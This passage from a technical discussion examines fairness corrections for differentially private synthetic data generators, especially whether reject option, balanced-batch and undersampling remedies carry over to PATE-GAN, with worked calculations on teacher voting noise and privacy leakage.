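Reject option and equalised odds adjustment must be tuned on records with known outcomes, which also creates a privacy risk if those records are real. In their main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained AIM on 60% of the real data, tuned the adjustments on another 20% and tested on the rest. The privacy guarantee covers the people whose records trained AIM but not those whose records tuned the adjustments. If only five people in the tuning data are high earners from a small group, one of them can change the group's measured true positive rate by 20 percentage points, which can change the published adjustment.

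To check whether the leak affected their conclusions, the two researchers repeated the test without it. They ran AIM on 80% of the data and split the synthetic output into a training part and a tuning part, so that the privacy guarantee covered everyone. Reject option and equalised odds adjustment still gave the best results, although the noise in the tuning data had a more visible effect below ε = 1. A user without access to real records can follow the same procedure.

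These corrections also depend on the recipient of the data. Both require each person's group when the classifier makes its decision, and a lender may not be allowed to use that information. As Golob and colleagues point out, a publisher cannot make recipients apply a correction, while a change to the generator that narrows the gap reaches all of them.

### Which remedies would carry over to PATE-GAN

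Anyone could apply the corrections to a classifier trained on PATE-GAN data, but there may be nothing to correct if the classifier predicts "no" for almost everyone, as one did in the experiment by Pereira and colleagues. Angelozzi and Arcolezi likewise limit their conclusions to count-based generators that keep most of the useful information.

Training a separate PATE-GAN for each group would fix the group sizes, because noisy counts would determine them. Andrey and colleagues proved their guarantee for any private generator, though they tested only count-based ones. The records might still be poor. With ten teachers, each would get about 49 of the 492 card frauds. At λ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the budget would allow about 10,400 labels, all for frauds, compared with about 18 fraud labels when one PATE-GAN trains on all the records. But the noise would overturn a unanimous vote of ten teachers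 49.75% of the time, so the label would be right only 50.25% of the time. That margin of 0.25 percentage points over an even split is half the chance variation in 10,400 labels. With 49 teachers, each would have about ten frauds and the margin would be about 2.5 times the chance variation, enough to learn something simple about frauds but not how their columns relate.

PFGuard's balanced batches fit PATE-GAN better, because they keep all the teachers and change only how each one trains. Dividing the frauds evenly would give each of the 284 teachers one or two, whereas a random split leaves about 50 with none. If half of a teacher's real records are frauds, an idealised teacher votes "real" on generated frauds until frauds make up half of the generator's output. The votes would then push the generator towards frauds instead of away from them. Afterwards, the curator could use a noisy count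 to restore the true share by discarding synthetic frauds.

Two of the original problems would remain. A teacher trained repeatedly on the same two frauds may recognise little else, and the student would still get no labels on frauds if the generator stopped making them. Refusing votes, as FairPATE does, would not help with the second problem and would leave the student with fewer labels.

Undersampling is easy to add but would shrink PATE-GAN's teacher ensemble. With one teacher per 1,000 records, a balanced version of Adult would have seven teachers instead of 49. At λ = 0.1, the noise would overturn a unanimous vote 34% of the time instead of 1%.

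The causal cuts do not carry over to PATE-GAN, because it generates all columns at once and has no separate links to cut. FLIP is a different generator from PATE-GAN and uses a different kind of noise.

Any remedy that changes the teachers would also need an implementation that keeps their data partitions separate. In the version of synthcity that Ganev and colleagues audited, every teacher eventually trains on all the records. Balanced batches there would show the same few rare records to every teacher, exposing the people the remedy is meant to help.
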